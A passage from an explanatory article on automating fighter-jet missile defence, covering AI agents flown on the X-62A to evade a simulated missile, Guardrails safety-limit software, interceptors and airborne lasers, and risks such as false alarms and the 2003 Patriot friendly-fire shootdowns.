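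The agent then took control and reacted to the missile. The test combined a real F-16 with a computer-generated surface-to-air missile, a setup the military calls a live, virtual and constructive environment.

A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back the controls and either landed or set up another run. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or planned test conditions, across about half a dozen flights.

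The software also changed during the campaign. Engineers could recreate an agent's flight behavior in simulation, correct it and send an update to the aircraft within hours. According to Autonomy Global, the team sometimes updated the software overnight and flew again the next day. This is a good way to improve an agent, but it means the 100 test points cover several agents, and perhaps several versions of each.

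### Familiar turns and a strange dive

Wu recognised most of what the agents did. Sometimes the aircraft rolled upside down and pulled, much like the start of the split-S that Akdağ describes, and at other times it weaved.

Autonomy Global reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, the aircraft's limit, and stayed above minimum speeds. A standard F-16 can pull 9 g. At 300 m/s, a 6 g turn changes the aircraft's heading by about 11 degrees a second, compared with 17 at 9 g. In the last half second before impact, a 6 g turn moves the aircraft about 7 metres sideways, which would leave it inside a 10-metre lethal radius, while a 9 g turn moves it about 11 metres.

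The flights therefore couldn't show how well an agent would use an F-16's full turning ability at the last moment. But the lower limit may be realistic for an unconscious pilot, since Auto GCAS normally pulls only 5 g.

Some manoeuvres were unfamiliar. Wang recalled an agent that banked right and pushed to go left, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The aircraft swung left in a wide outside turn and then nosed over into a dive. The push produced negative g, so the crew floated up out of their seats.

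This makes some geometric sense, because when an aircraft is banked steeply to the right, pulling back on the stick takes it right and pushing forward takes it left. The missile has to correct for the leftward movement however the aircraft produces it, so an agent has no reason to avoid negative g unless its training penalises it or a limit forbids it. People tolerate negative g much less well than positive g, and an unconscious pilot's head and arms would be thrown about. The published accounts don't reveal whether the manoeuvre defeated the missile.

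Wang, who was in the front seat, called the flight "extremely nauseating", which fits the warning by Lyons and colleagues about airsickness during automatic evasion. One engineer's experience is weak evidence, but it comes from a real flight.

### What the flights measured

The team wanted to know whether agents would behave in the air as they had in simulation. Wu, Wang and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed Martin manager on the project, all told Aerospace America that the method had worked. Lockheed Martin describes the transfer from simulation to flight as "robust". Neither account includes measurements, such as how far the flown paths departed from the simulated ones, and everyone quoted had helped run the project.

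Lockheed Martin also had the students test software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The software could eventually be as useful as the manoeuvres, because a growing mismatch might mean that an agent is operating outside the conditions it trained for.

A manoeuvre can closely match the simulation and still be undesirable. Pilots don't usually turn with negative g, but the agent may have done exactly the same in simulation. The students could have watched such a turn beforehand without realising how it would feel, because a simulator on the ground can't reproduce the sustained sensation of floating out of the seat.

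The project did not produce a survival rate. In some scenarios escape was impossible, so the share of missiles dodged would depend heavily on which scenarios the team chose. Each agent also flew few runs, only 20 if five agents shared 100 runs equally. An agent that escaped in 16 of 20 runs might have a true survival rate from about 58% to 92%. No one has published a comparison with human pilots flying the same scenarios.

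The agents got their information about the missile from the simulation, and the accounts don't specify whether that information included realistic errors. Have Remy therefore doesn't resolve the largest doubt about the simulations by Niu and colleagues, which is how much survival depends on perfect tracking. The accounts also don't mention the agents releasing decoys, so the flights apparently tested only the steering part of the defence.

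### The crew had already handed over control

In February 2026, OJ Sanchez, then head of Skunk Works, told reporters that when the warning came "the pilot didn't have to do anything". Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* quotes him as adding that the aircraft responded in a way that would keep the pilot alive. This is accurate for the seconds after the warning, but the crew had already chosen the agent and pressed "go". They had consented in advance, as a crew does when it switches a flare dispenser to automatic. No test showed an aircraft detecting that its pilot was unresponsive and taking over for that reason.

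Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project to Auto GCAS, which can save pilots who are short of oxygen. The comparison fits the project's goal, but Auto GCAS automatically determines when to take the controls, and Have Remy didn't test that step. The crew knew an attack was coming and wanted the computer to fly.

Some secondary reports overstate the tests. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026) describes a simulated warning in its first paragraph, despite its headline. It also refers to a "May 2026 demonstration", although the flights took place in autumn 2025 and Lockheed Martin announced them on 23 February 2026. Both MiGFlug and Defense One say the AI detected the missile, and MiGFlug adds that it used the aircraft's sensors, but there was no real missile to detect.

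### Safety limits without a safety pilot

During Have Remy, the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded a safety limit. An unconscious pilot can't do that, so an operational system would have to keep the agent within safety limits automatically.

Singletary and colleagues tested one way of doing this on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, called Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It finds the smallest margin that would remain to any limit along the way, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

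final command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

- h is the predicted margin, which counts as zero if a limit would be breached.
- β is a positive constant that sets how abruptly the software steps in.
- λ is the share of control that goes to the backup manoeuvre.

Far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot flies normally. At a limit, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup manoeuvre has full control. In between, the pilot and the backup manoeuvre share control. This is smoother than a system that takes over completely at the last moment. The method is from the same mathematical family as the ground-avoidance design by Altunkaya and Özkol, which had been tested only in simulation.

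Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another it kept the commanded g between 0.2 and 4, though the measured g overshot slightly because the controls take time to respond. Guardrails passed all 14 test points. A minimum of 0.2 g would have ruled out the negative-g turn that Wang experienced.

The method can supervise an AI agent in the same way, but a level turn would be a poor backup during a missile attack because a missile can easily follow a steady turn. A combat version would need a better backup manoeuvre and could drop limits that exist only for testing, such as the boundary of the test range.

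In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by their users. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, this was part of a project called Have Holidays, which also put another supplier's agent on the aircraft. The project adds to the evidence that the limits can be separate from the agent, so engineers could replace one without redesigning the other.

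### Using the aircraft's own sensors

Other flights have tested agents against real aircraft, with increasingly realistic information about where the opponent was.

| Flights | Opponent | How the agent knew where it was |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | From the simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | The two aircraft exchanged data |
| Gripen E, May to June 2025 | Gripen D with a human crew | The Gripen E's sensors, with a radar aircraft's help in some runs |
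| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | From the simulation |
| X-62A, Have Heat, April 2026 | T-38 jet trainer | An infrared sensor pod on the X-62A |

In Have Heat, an AI agent used live data from an infrared pod under the X-62A, which Have Remy had lacked, to find a T-38 and fly to intercept it. The Air Force announced the results on 4 August 2026, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the target while the agent flew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the agent in Have Heat both locked onto the target and flew the aircraft.

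This shows that an agent can control a fighter using real measurements, errors included. It is a big step towards automatic evasion, but the task was easier in several ways. A T-38 is much larger and slower than a missile, and none of the accounts describes this one as trying to escape. The pod was also built to search for aircraft, whereas a missile warning system has to watch for small, fast objects from every direction and decide within a second or so whether an alarm is real. And an agent that loses track of its target during an intercept can often try again.

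The X-62A will soon also have a radar, which could give an agent the distance to an object as well as its direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force expects to finish installing it by the end of 2026 and begin fuller tests in early 2027.

### From a test aircraft to ordinary fighters

There is only one X-62A, and its computers differ from those of a squadron F-16. To address these limits, the VENOM programme, run by DARPA and the Air Force, has modified six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so that AI agents can fly them. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that the aircraft made their first check flights in June 2026 and that an agent controlled one in flight in July.

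DARPA (2026) says the modification automates the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. This suggests that engineers could add a missile-evasion agent to an existing fighter without rewriting its main flight software. The pilot can pass control to the agent, or take it back, with one switch. Because a human still operates the switch, the modification does not solve the problem of an unresponsive pilot. A pilot took off by hand and stayed ready to take over throughout.

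The July announcement doesn't mention missile evasion. DARPA next plans to use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents in combat beyond visual range. It eventually wants human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. James Valpiani, the DARPA manager then in charge, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it.

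In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on three flights of the Gripen E, a fighter already in production. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew on the third flight. The Gripen E's sensors found the opponent, and Centaur flew the aircraft into position and cued the pilot to fire a simulated weapon. A radar aircraft supplied extra information, but the team switched off some of this support in certain runs to test how the agent performed without it.

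That last test matters for missile defence because an agent might lose its data link or a sensor during an attack. Saab has published no figures on how much worse Centaur did without the support, so the trial shows that the team considered the problem but not how well the agent handled it.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. After training for millions of simulated flight hours, they controlled the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026). Such combat can require a fighter to attack and then turn away from an incoming missile, but Saab has not reported a missile evasion in these trials. Sällström's *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (2026) reports that Saab sees the agents as helping pilots make tactical decisions or flying uncrewed aircraft alongside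 them.

InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, when it had planned to pick only three. An evasion agent that relied on a working missile warning system and released its own flares would be a natural candidate, but the Air Force has not announced such a test.

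## Could the aircraft shoot down the missile, or fire back?

No air force has announced an operational system that lets a fighter destroy missiles aimed at it. The US Air Force has been working on a small interceptor for this purpose since 2015. It ended its main project for a defensive laser in 2024 without putting one on a fighter.

Shooting down a missile and firing back at its launcher have very different consequences, though discussions of such systems often treat them together. An interceptor destroys the incoming missile, and a laser burns it or ruins its sensor. Either way, the target has nobody inside. Firing at the aircraft or battery that launched the missile may kill people, and it usually doesn't stop the missile already in flight. An argument for letting a computer launch an interceptor when the pilot doesn't respond therefore doesn't justify letting it fire back.

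### A missile to stop missiles

Hard kill is attractive because it should work however the missile finds its target. Aviation Week's *Raytheon To Build Mini-Missile Interceptor For Aircraft Self-Defense* gives the example of missiles with dual-band seekers, which can switch to a second frequency band when the aircraft jams the first. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PEO discusses future of Mobility*, Kevin Stamey, who manages the US Air Force's tanker and transport programmes, says he wants a defence that is "independent of that threat" as a last resort if jamming and decoys fail. Such a defence would still depend on sensors that can detect the missile.

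The main programme for fighters is the Miniature Self-Defense Munition (MSDM), which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) launched in 2015. According to TWZ's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles*, the laboratory wanted a very agile missile about one metre long, a third the length of the Sidewinder, American fighters' short-range missile. It also asked for a cheap passive seeker, which transmits nothing.

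Lockheed Martin's early concept used radar guidance instead. Air Force Magazine's *Miniature Self-Defense Munition Again on AFRL Docket* describes a plan in which the pilot detects a missile and fires the interceptor, which destroys the missile with a direct hit. This requires great accuracy, since many air-to-air missiles are less than 20 cm across. Because the pilot had to fire the interceptor, the original concept would not have helped an unconscious pilot.

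In 2016, Raytheon received a research contract worth up to $14 million for MSDM and a small missile for attacking aircraft. Trimble's *USAF Kicks Off Phase 2 Of New Mini-Missile* put the second phase of MSDM at $350 million. In 2020, Raytheon won a contract to develop a missile ready for flight tests. The first order was worth $93.4 million and was expected to be completed by October 2023, according to TWZ's *Tiny Missile Interceptor To Defend Aircraft Against Enemy Missile Attacks Moves Forward*.

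Neither the Air Force nor Raytheon has publicly reported an interception since then. In February 2026, TWZ could not find even a concept picture from Raytheon. The programme may have stalled or be continuing in secret.

More recent plans concern tankers and transports, which are easier targets and have more room for equipment. The Air Force's Large Aircraft Survivability Systems programme would combine sensors, processors and weapons on aircraft such as the KC-46 tanker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses* reports planned spending of $508 million through 2031, starting with a request for $68 million in the 2027 budget. The processors would work out which aircraft a missile is attacking and choose the best weapon against it. The budget documents quoted in the article don't specify whether the crew must approve the shot.

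Members of Congress consider this too slow. In its draft defence bill for 2027, the House Armed Services Committee asks for a plan to have an active system in initial service by the end of 2031, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Want USAF to Move Faster in Arming Tankers with Active Defenses*. Even if the Air Force meets that date, the system will go first on large aircraft with several crew members.

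The closest thing to a public demonstration was a 2012 test of a helicopter system. The Israeli company Rafael adapted the kind of interceptor used on armoured vehicles and stopped a rocket-propelled grenade. Such grenades are unguided and much slower than anti-aircraft missiles, so the test is weak evidence that a similar system could protect a fighter.

### Three moving objects

Engineers call this the target–attacker–defender problem, where the target is the aircraft, the attacker is the incoming missile and the defender is the interceptor. *Cooperative Guidance Strategy for Active Defense Spacecraft with Imperfect Information* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in space and divides it into two collision triangles, one between attacker and target and the other between attacker and defender. The defending side tries to make the attacker miss the target by as much as possible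 while reducing the defender's miss distance to zero.

To do this, the computer has to track the sideways distance between the vehicles in each pair, how fast that distance is changing, and the acceleration of all three vehicles. The fighter's instruments measure its own motion, and a data link could report the interceptor's. For the missile's motion, the computer has to rely on the warning sensors. The missile's acceleration is especially hard to estimate because the computer must infer it from a series of noisy position measurements.

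The interceptor must also reach the missile while the missile is still a safe distance away. Suppose all three fly along one line at constant speed, with the missile approaching from ahead. Then:

distance from aircraft at interception = launch distance × (interceptor speed − aircraft speed) / (missile speed + interceptor speed)

The launch distance is how far away the missile is when the interceptor leaves the aircraft. The MSDM's speed is not public, so the table uses an assumed average of 600 m/s. The other assumptions are that the aircraft flies at 300 m/s and that the interception must happen at least 500 metres from it. The missile speeds and detection distances are the extremes that Niu and colleagues used in their evasion study.

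| Missile speed | Distance at detection | Latest launch distance | Time from detection to latest launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m/s | 5 km | 3.3 km | 1.0 s |
| 1,400 m/s | 15 km | 3.3 km | 6.9 s |
| 800 m/s | 5 km | 2.3 km | 2.4 s |
| 800 m/s | 15 km | 2.3 km | 11.5 s |

In the fastest attack, passing on the warning and computing a response would take 0.3 to 0.7 seconds of the one second available, by Randleff's estimates. That would leave the pilot at most 0.7 seconds to understand and approve a request. An interceptor averaging 900 m/s would add about 0.8 seconds, which is still very little. If the missile is detected at 15 km, there is time to ask the pilot for approval.

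A missile approaching from behind is harder to intercept because the interceptor leaves the aircraft already moving forward at 300 m/s, away from the missile. The interceptor must first turn around or cancel that speed with its motor, which helps explain why AFRL wanted such an agile design.

The aircraft can help the interceptor by drawing the missile towards a place the interceptor can reach. This works because a missile that follows proportional navigation responds to the aircraft's movements and not to the interceptor's. The research on escape regions described earlier relies on this kind of cooperation.

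However, a hard turn at the wrong moment can make the missile harder to intercept. With a navigation constant of 4, a missile chasing an aircraft in a steady 5 g turn needs up to 10 g, and an interceptor using the same guidance rule against that missile would need up to 20 g. The best turn for dodging the missile may therefore be a poor one for shooting it down, so a computer controlling both the turn and the interception would have to plan them together. If the pilot were unconscious and the aircraft had no automatic manoeuvring, the interceptor would have to work with whatever path the aircraft happened to follow.

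A more advanced missile might also dodge the defender. In one of the guidance rules Li and colleagues use, the attacker pursues the target until the defender is on course to pass within lethal range, then turns to evade it. They used reinforcement learning to train software that steers the target and defender together without full knowledge of how sharply the attacker can turn. In simulation, the software outperformed a standard optimal guidance law that needed more prior information. The simulated vehicles moved at constant speed without air resistance, so the result supports the general method more than any design for a fighter.

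### How ships do it

Warships have had automatic hard-kill defences for decades. The American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, is a radar-controlled 20 mm gun for destroying missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode it searches for approaching objects, checks whether their speed and course make them a threat, and opens fire without waiting for the crew's approval. The crew consents in advance by choosing this mode, as with an automatic flare dispenser, and can make the gun hold fire.

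An automatic gun such as the Phalanx can protect a ship's crew only if someone has authorized it to fire in advance. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was on standby when an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles in the Persian Gulf in 1987. The attack killed 37 sailors. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea.

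A fighter could copy Phalanx's switch, but not its gun. Phalanx weighs about six tonnes, around two-thirds as much as an empty F-16, and is effective only to about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 800 m/s takes 1.9 seconds to cover that distance to a slow-moving ship, but a 1,400 m/s missile and a fighter meeting head-on would close it in 0.9 seconds. Missiles can also approach a fighter from any direction, including below, while a ship faces attacks only from the side and above.

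Debris is also a greater danger to aircraft than to ships, because a ship's hull can withstand fragments that would wreck a jet engine. If the interceptor broke up a 1,400 m/s missile 500 metres ahead of the fighter, pieces that kept most of their speed would arrive about 0.3 seconds later. A 5 g turn begun at the moment of interception would move the fighter only about 2 metres by then, so the fighter would need to start turning beforehand. If the interceptor missed, the missile itself would arrive in about 0.3 seconds, leaving no time for a second attempt. Launching several interceptors at once would improve the odds but use up the supply faster. In 2018 the US Navy asked companies about systems for support aircraft that could do this.

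Other aircraft complicate the decision to fire. A fighter usually flies with at least one wingman, who may be close to the interceptor's path, and an interceptor that misses its target could home on something else. The wingman may also launch a missile that passes nearby and looks like an attack. The system would need to locate friendly aircraft and missiles before it launched, and the fastest attacks would leave only a second or so to do this.

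The number of interceptors is another limit. TWZ points out that a tanker might reload its launchers from inside the fuselage during flight. A fighter cannot, and wasting one of four interceptors on a false alarm is a much greater loss than wasting a few flares.

### Lasers

A laser would not depend on a limited supply of interceptors, but it would need electrical power and cooling. Its effect on a missile depends on how much energy reaches it. *AVIC graphic surfaces depicting a high-energy laser on J-36* (Cazalet, 2026) distinguishes dazzling a sensor temporarily, damaging it permanently and burning through the missile's body. Dazzling needs the least energy and works at the longest range. Burning through the body usually works only within several kilometres, because the beam spreads and the air absorbs or distorts some of it. Even under ideal conditions, doubling the distance cuts the intensity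 of a focused beam to about a quarter.

Dazzling a missile's seeker with a laser is a form of soft kill, and many large military aircraft already carry lasers for it. These lasers are meant for heat-seeking missiles and don't affect radar-guided ones, which have no optical sensor to blind. A laser would have to burn a radar-guided missile to stop it, and if the missile were closing at 1,700 m/s, the laser would have less than two seconds to do so over the last 3 km.

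A blinded missile that was already on a collision course may still hit an aircraft that continues straight ahead. If the laser blinds the missile one second before impact, a 5 g turn would move the aircraft about 25 metres off its original path, probably enough to escape many warheads. If the pilot is unconscious, a laser that damages only the sensor therefore works best when the aircraft also turns automatically.

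The US Air Force's Self-Protect High Energy Laser Demonstrator, or SHiELD, was meant to defend a fighter against missiles launched from the ground or air, using a laser in a pod under the aircraft. On 23 April 2019 a substitute laser shot down several air-launched missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Research Laboratory completes successful shoot down of air-launched missiles*. Hughes's *Missile shootdown marks programme milestone for AFRL's SHiELD* reports that the laser was on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico. The test showed that a laser could bring down a missile, but it did not address the hardest parts of the project, which were fitting the weapon into a pod and keeping the beam steady in the turbulent air around a fast aircraft.

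SHiELD's first full flight test, which Breaking Defense reported had slipped from 2021 to 2023 and then to 2024, never took place. In *Another Dead End for Airborne Lasers* (Military.com, 2024), the programme manager said that SHiELD had concluded, that no further tests were planned, and that the Air Force had not installed a laser pod on a fighter. The Air Force then handed its airborne laser work to an Army office, according to Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Giving Up on Airborne Laser Weapons (For Now)*.

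Interest has since revived. In March 2026 the Israeli company Elbit said it would develop lasers for Israel's fighters and helicopters. According to Greenberg (2026), *Israel to mount lasers on fighter jets and helicopters*, Elbit's chief executive described the engineering as well advanced, but the company gave no timetable. He expects a laser above the clouds to reach farther than Israel's ground-based Iron Beam, which has a range of 2 to 10 km. By August the Pentagon was also looking for more compact weapons of this kind, according to Aviation Week's *Pentagon Wants Lighter Directed-Energy Weapons For Airborne Use*.

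Germany has hired the missile maker MBDA to build an airborne laser demonstrator, according to hartpunkt's *MBDA Deutschland soll Airborne-Laser-Demonstrator für die Bundeswehr entwickeln* (2026). *Η MBDA αναπτύσσει αερομεταφερόμενο όπλο λέιζερ για την Bundeswehr* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) says flight tests are due in 2031. The laser is meant to equip combat aircraft against drones and cruise missiles, *Airborne Laser Weapon For Tactical Aircraft Being Developed By Germany* (Newdick, 2026) reports. Most cruise missiles are subsonic and aimed at ground targets, so a laser has longer to burn them than it would a missile chasing its own aircraft. Elbit's chief executive also spoke mainly of drone swarms and threats to Israeli territory. Success in either project wouldn't automatically give a fighter a way to defend itself.

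China may be closer to that specific use, but the evidence is an advertising poster from the manufacturer AVIC. A photograph of the poster, which appeared online in September 2026, shows a laser under the nose of the new J-36 fighter. The poster lists a weight below 380 kg. The power figure is partly hidden, but Cazalet reads it as at least 100 kilowatts. He thinks the laser is most likely meant for missile defence. It isn't clear whether AVIC intends the laser for the first production aircraft or a later version, and the poster doesn't show that the weapon works.

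### Firing at the launcher

Return fire rarely saves the aircraft from the missile that prompted it. If the launcher is 20 km away and both sides' missiles average 1,000 m/s, each takes about 20 seconds to arrive, so the fighter's missile, fired second, lands after the enemy's. Destroying the launcher doesn't stop a heat-seeking missile already in flight. Some radar-guided missiles depend on a radar on the ground or on the launching aircraft, and attacking that radar may help by making its operators switch it off. The American HARM missile, which homes on radars, has a self-protection mode for this purpose, in which the aircraft's warning receiver supplies the target and the crew fires.

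Identifying the launcher is also much harder than identifying the threat. An approaching missile is dangerous whoever fired it, so destroying it is almost always right, but the launcher may be hidden, close to civilians or on the aircraft's own side. When USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s in 2024, an interceptor could have protected the aircraft without hurting anyone, while automatic return fire would have targeted an American cruiser with hundreds of people aboard.

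The technology for a computer to fire at another aircraft already exists. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) describes two tests from late 2025 in which uncrewed jets shot down target drones with air-to-air missiles. Turkey's Kizilelma found and tracked its target with its own radar. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat used tracking data from a crewed fighter and fired after an operator on a third aircraft gave permission. A person probably authorised the Turkish shot too, though the jet's maker, Baykar, wants later versions to intercept targets autonomously. Both tests were planned attacks on known targets in controlled airspace, which is simpler than working out who has just fired a missile.

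The hardware for defence and attack may also overlap. Elbit's chief executive said that a high-power laser "is not just a defensive weapon", and a missile agile enough to hit another missile could probably hit an aircraft. US policy has separate provisions for weapons that defend crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but a fighter with either weapon would still need software that limited automatic fire to incoming missiles. Otherwise, if the pilot did not respond, their advance consent to interception could also let the aircraft fire at the people who launched the missile.

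## How could automatic defence go wrong, and do pilots accept it?

A computer that launches interceptors on its own must be able to tell a missile from an aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft that their software had classified as missiles, killing three aircrew. Patriot fires from the ground, and its crews had more time than a fighter pilot would, but few automatic missile defences have such a detailed public record of mistakes in war. Even when the missile is real, a fighter's automatic response could injure the pilot, hit another aircraft or use up the decoys.

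### False and spoofed warnings

Sunlight glinting off water, a fire on the ground or a wingman's missile launch can cause a false alarm in an infrared warning sensor. Software can remove many of these false alarms by checking whether the signal persists, but an extra half second of checking uses up a sixth of the time in a three-second attack.

An enemy could also trigger warnings on purpose. A transmitter that imitates a missile battery's radar can cost much less than a missile, and a dispenser in automatic mode might keep releasing chaff until it ran out. Air forces rarely publish how often their warning systems raise false alarms, so outsiders can't judge how serious either problem is for a particular fighter.

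A pilot can respond wrongly even to an accurate warning. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the first Patriot shootdown. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot was in real danger, so chaff or a hard turn would have been sensible. The mistake about whose radar it was endangered people on the ground only when the aircraft attacked.

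### Aircraft classified as missiles

In the first shootdown, on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

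The inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The classification rules in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado's flight path matched them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification query.
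- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and it followed its rules of engagement. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. A fighter with a missile three seconds away has no time to wait for better information.

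Because people approved this shot, it is weaker evidence against fully automatic fire than it first appears, and it is also poor evidence for consent mode. The psychologist Hawley, who helped the US Army examine both shootdowns, attributes them partly to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007). The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In the second shootdown, the software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and operators' training did not cover it. Hawley therefore places much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders.

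Patriot's error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. With 60 batteries operating, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could occur.

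The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. A fighter's computer must also distinguish rare attacks from many harmless flights, but its pilot may be unable to intervene.

### Harm from the manoeuvre

An evasive turn can fly the aircraft into the ground. In a split-S, one of the standard escapes, a fighter pulling 6 g at 300 m/s loses roughly 3 km of height, and more if it speeds up on the way down. Ground collision avoidance would have to block such a manoeuvre before it starts, because even the hardest pull-up may not save the aircraft once it is halfway through.

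A wingman is harder to protect because he moves too. In a level 5 g turn at 300 m/s, a fighter moves 500 metres sideways in about five seconds, enough to reach a nearby aircraft's path. If both aircraft detect the same missile, their computers may steer them onto crossing paths. Auto ACAS, which steers fighters away from each other, could prevent this, but it is not yet in service.

The acceleration can also injure the pilot. A head and helmet together weigh about 7 kg, so at 6 g the neck must support the equivalent of 42 kg. A pilot who expects the turn can brace for it, but one who is looking over his shoulder for the missile when the computer turns the aircraft may be hurt, and an unconscious pilot can't brace at all. In their NATO study, Lyons and colleagues warned that existing restraints would not hold pilots adequately in aircraft capable of more extreme manoeuvres.

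Hard turning may also keep an unconscious pilot from waking, since people regain consciousness later when the acceleration falls slowly. A second hard turn could make a pilot who has just woken pass out again. These risks might be unavoidable when evading a missile, but a false alarm would expose the pilot to them needlessly.

### A struggle over the controls

A pilot who wakes during an automatic manoeuvre may fight it. Ocho, the student whom Auto GCAS saved in 2016, said he felt as if he were waking up in bed and that what he saw and heard "doesn't really make sense". According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he took perhaps 30 seconds to bring the F-16 under control. His first pull happened to help because the aircraft needed to climb, and the computer was already pulling up. During a missile evasion, the computer might put the aircraft into a dive, and the same instinctive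 pull would work against it.

The pilot may also move the stick by accident. Lyons and colleagues describe how changing acceleration can shake the pilot's body and cause unwanted control inputs. If the software treats any force on the stick as an override, a limp arm could cancel the evasion, but if it ignores the stick, a conscious pilot can't correct a bad manoeuvre. A separate switch is a more reliable way to tell a deliberate override from an accidental movement, provided that a confused pilot can find it.

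In 2018 and 2019, flight control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down, each time because of a false reading from a single sensor. The crews tried to counter it but lost control, and 346 people died. A fighter that manoeuvred automatically in response to one warning sensor would have the same weakness, and its pilot would have less time to work out what was happening.

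In AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of a NATO symposium, the engineer Irving Statler argued that the trouble usually comes from partial automation, which leaves a person responsible for a decision but dependent on the machine for the information. He wanted designers to ask first what they expected the human to be able to do. For missile evasion, that has to include what they expect of a pilot who wakes up partway through the manoeuvre.

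### Wasted decoys

An occasional false alarm wastes only a few cartridges, but an enemy could trigger repeated false alarms to use up the supply before launching a real attack. An alert pilot might notice the pattern and switch the dispenser to manual, but an unconscious pilot would depend on whatever limit the programmers had set on automatic releases.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A simple calculation can help decide which responses to automate. It uses three quantities:

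- p is the chance that the warning is true.
- b is the gain in the aircraft's chance of survival from acting on a true warning.
- c is the chance that acting on a false warning destroys an aircraft.

On average, acting on a warning saves p × b aircraft and costs (1 − p) × c. The saving is larger than the cost when:

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a response raises the chance of surviving a real missile from 40% to 80%, so b is 0.4. Flares rarely do harm, so we can assume c is 0.001. The threshold is then about 0.25%, and releasing flares is worthwhile even if only one warning in 400 is true. An interceptor might hit a wingman, so if we assume c is 0.05, the threshold rises to about 11%, or one true warning in nine. These values are illustrative because nobody has published measurements for a fighter.

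The record from Iraq gives a rough idea of how rare true warnings might be. The nine ballistic missiles there were aimed at ground targets, but suppose that fighters were attacked at the same rate, nine times in 41,000 sorties. If the warning system detected every attack and raised a false alarm on one sortie in a hundred, it would give nine true warnings and about 410 false ones, so p would be about 2%.

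| Automatic response | Threshold for p | Aircraft saved in 9 real attacks | Aircraft lost to 410 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flares (c = 0.001) | 0.25% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Interceptor (c = 0.05) | 11% | 3.6 | 20.5 |

On these assumptions, automatic flares save about nine times as many aircraft as they destroy, while automatic interceptors destroy more than they save. Even an interceptor that turned certain death into certain survival (b = 1) would destroy more than it saved, because its threshold would be 4.8%, still above 2%. An automatic manoeuvre probably falls between the two, and would be worthwhile here only if fewer than about one false activation in 114 destroyed an aircraft.

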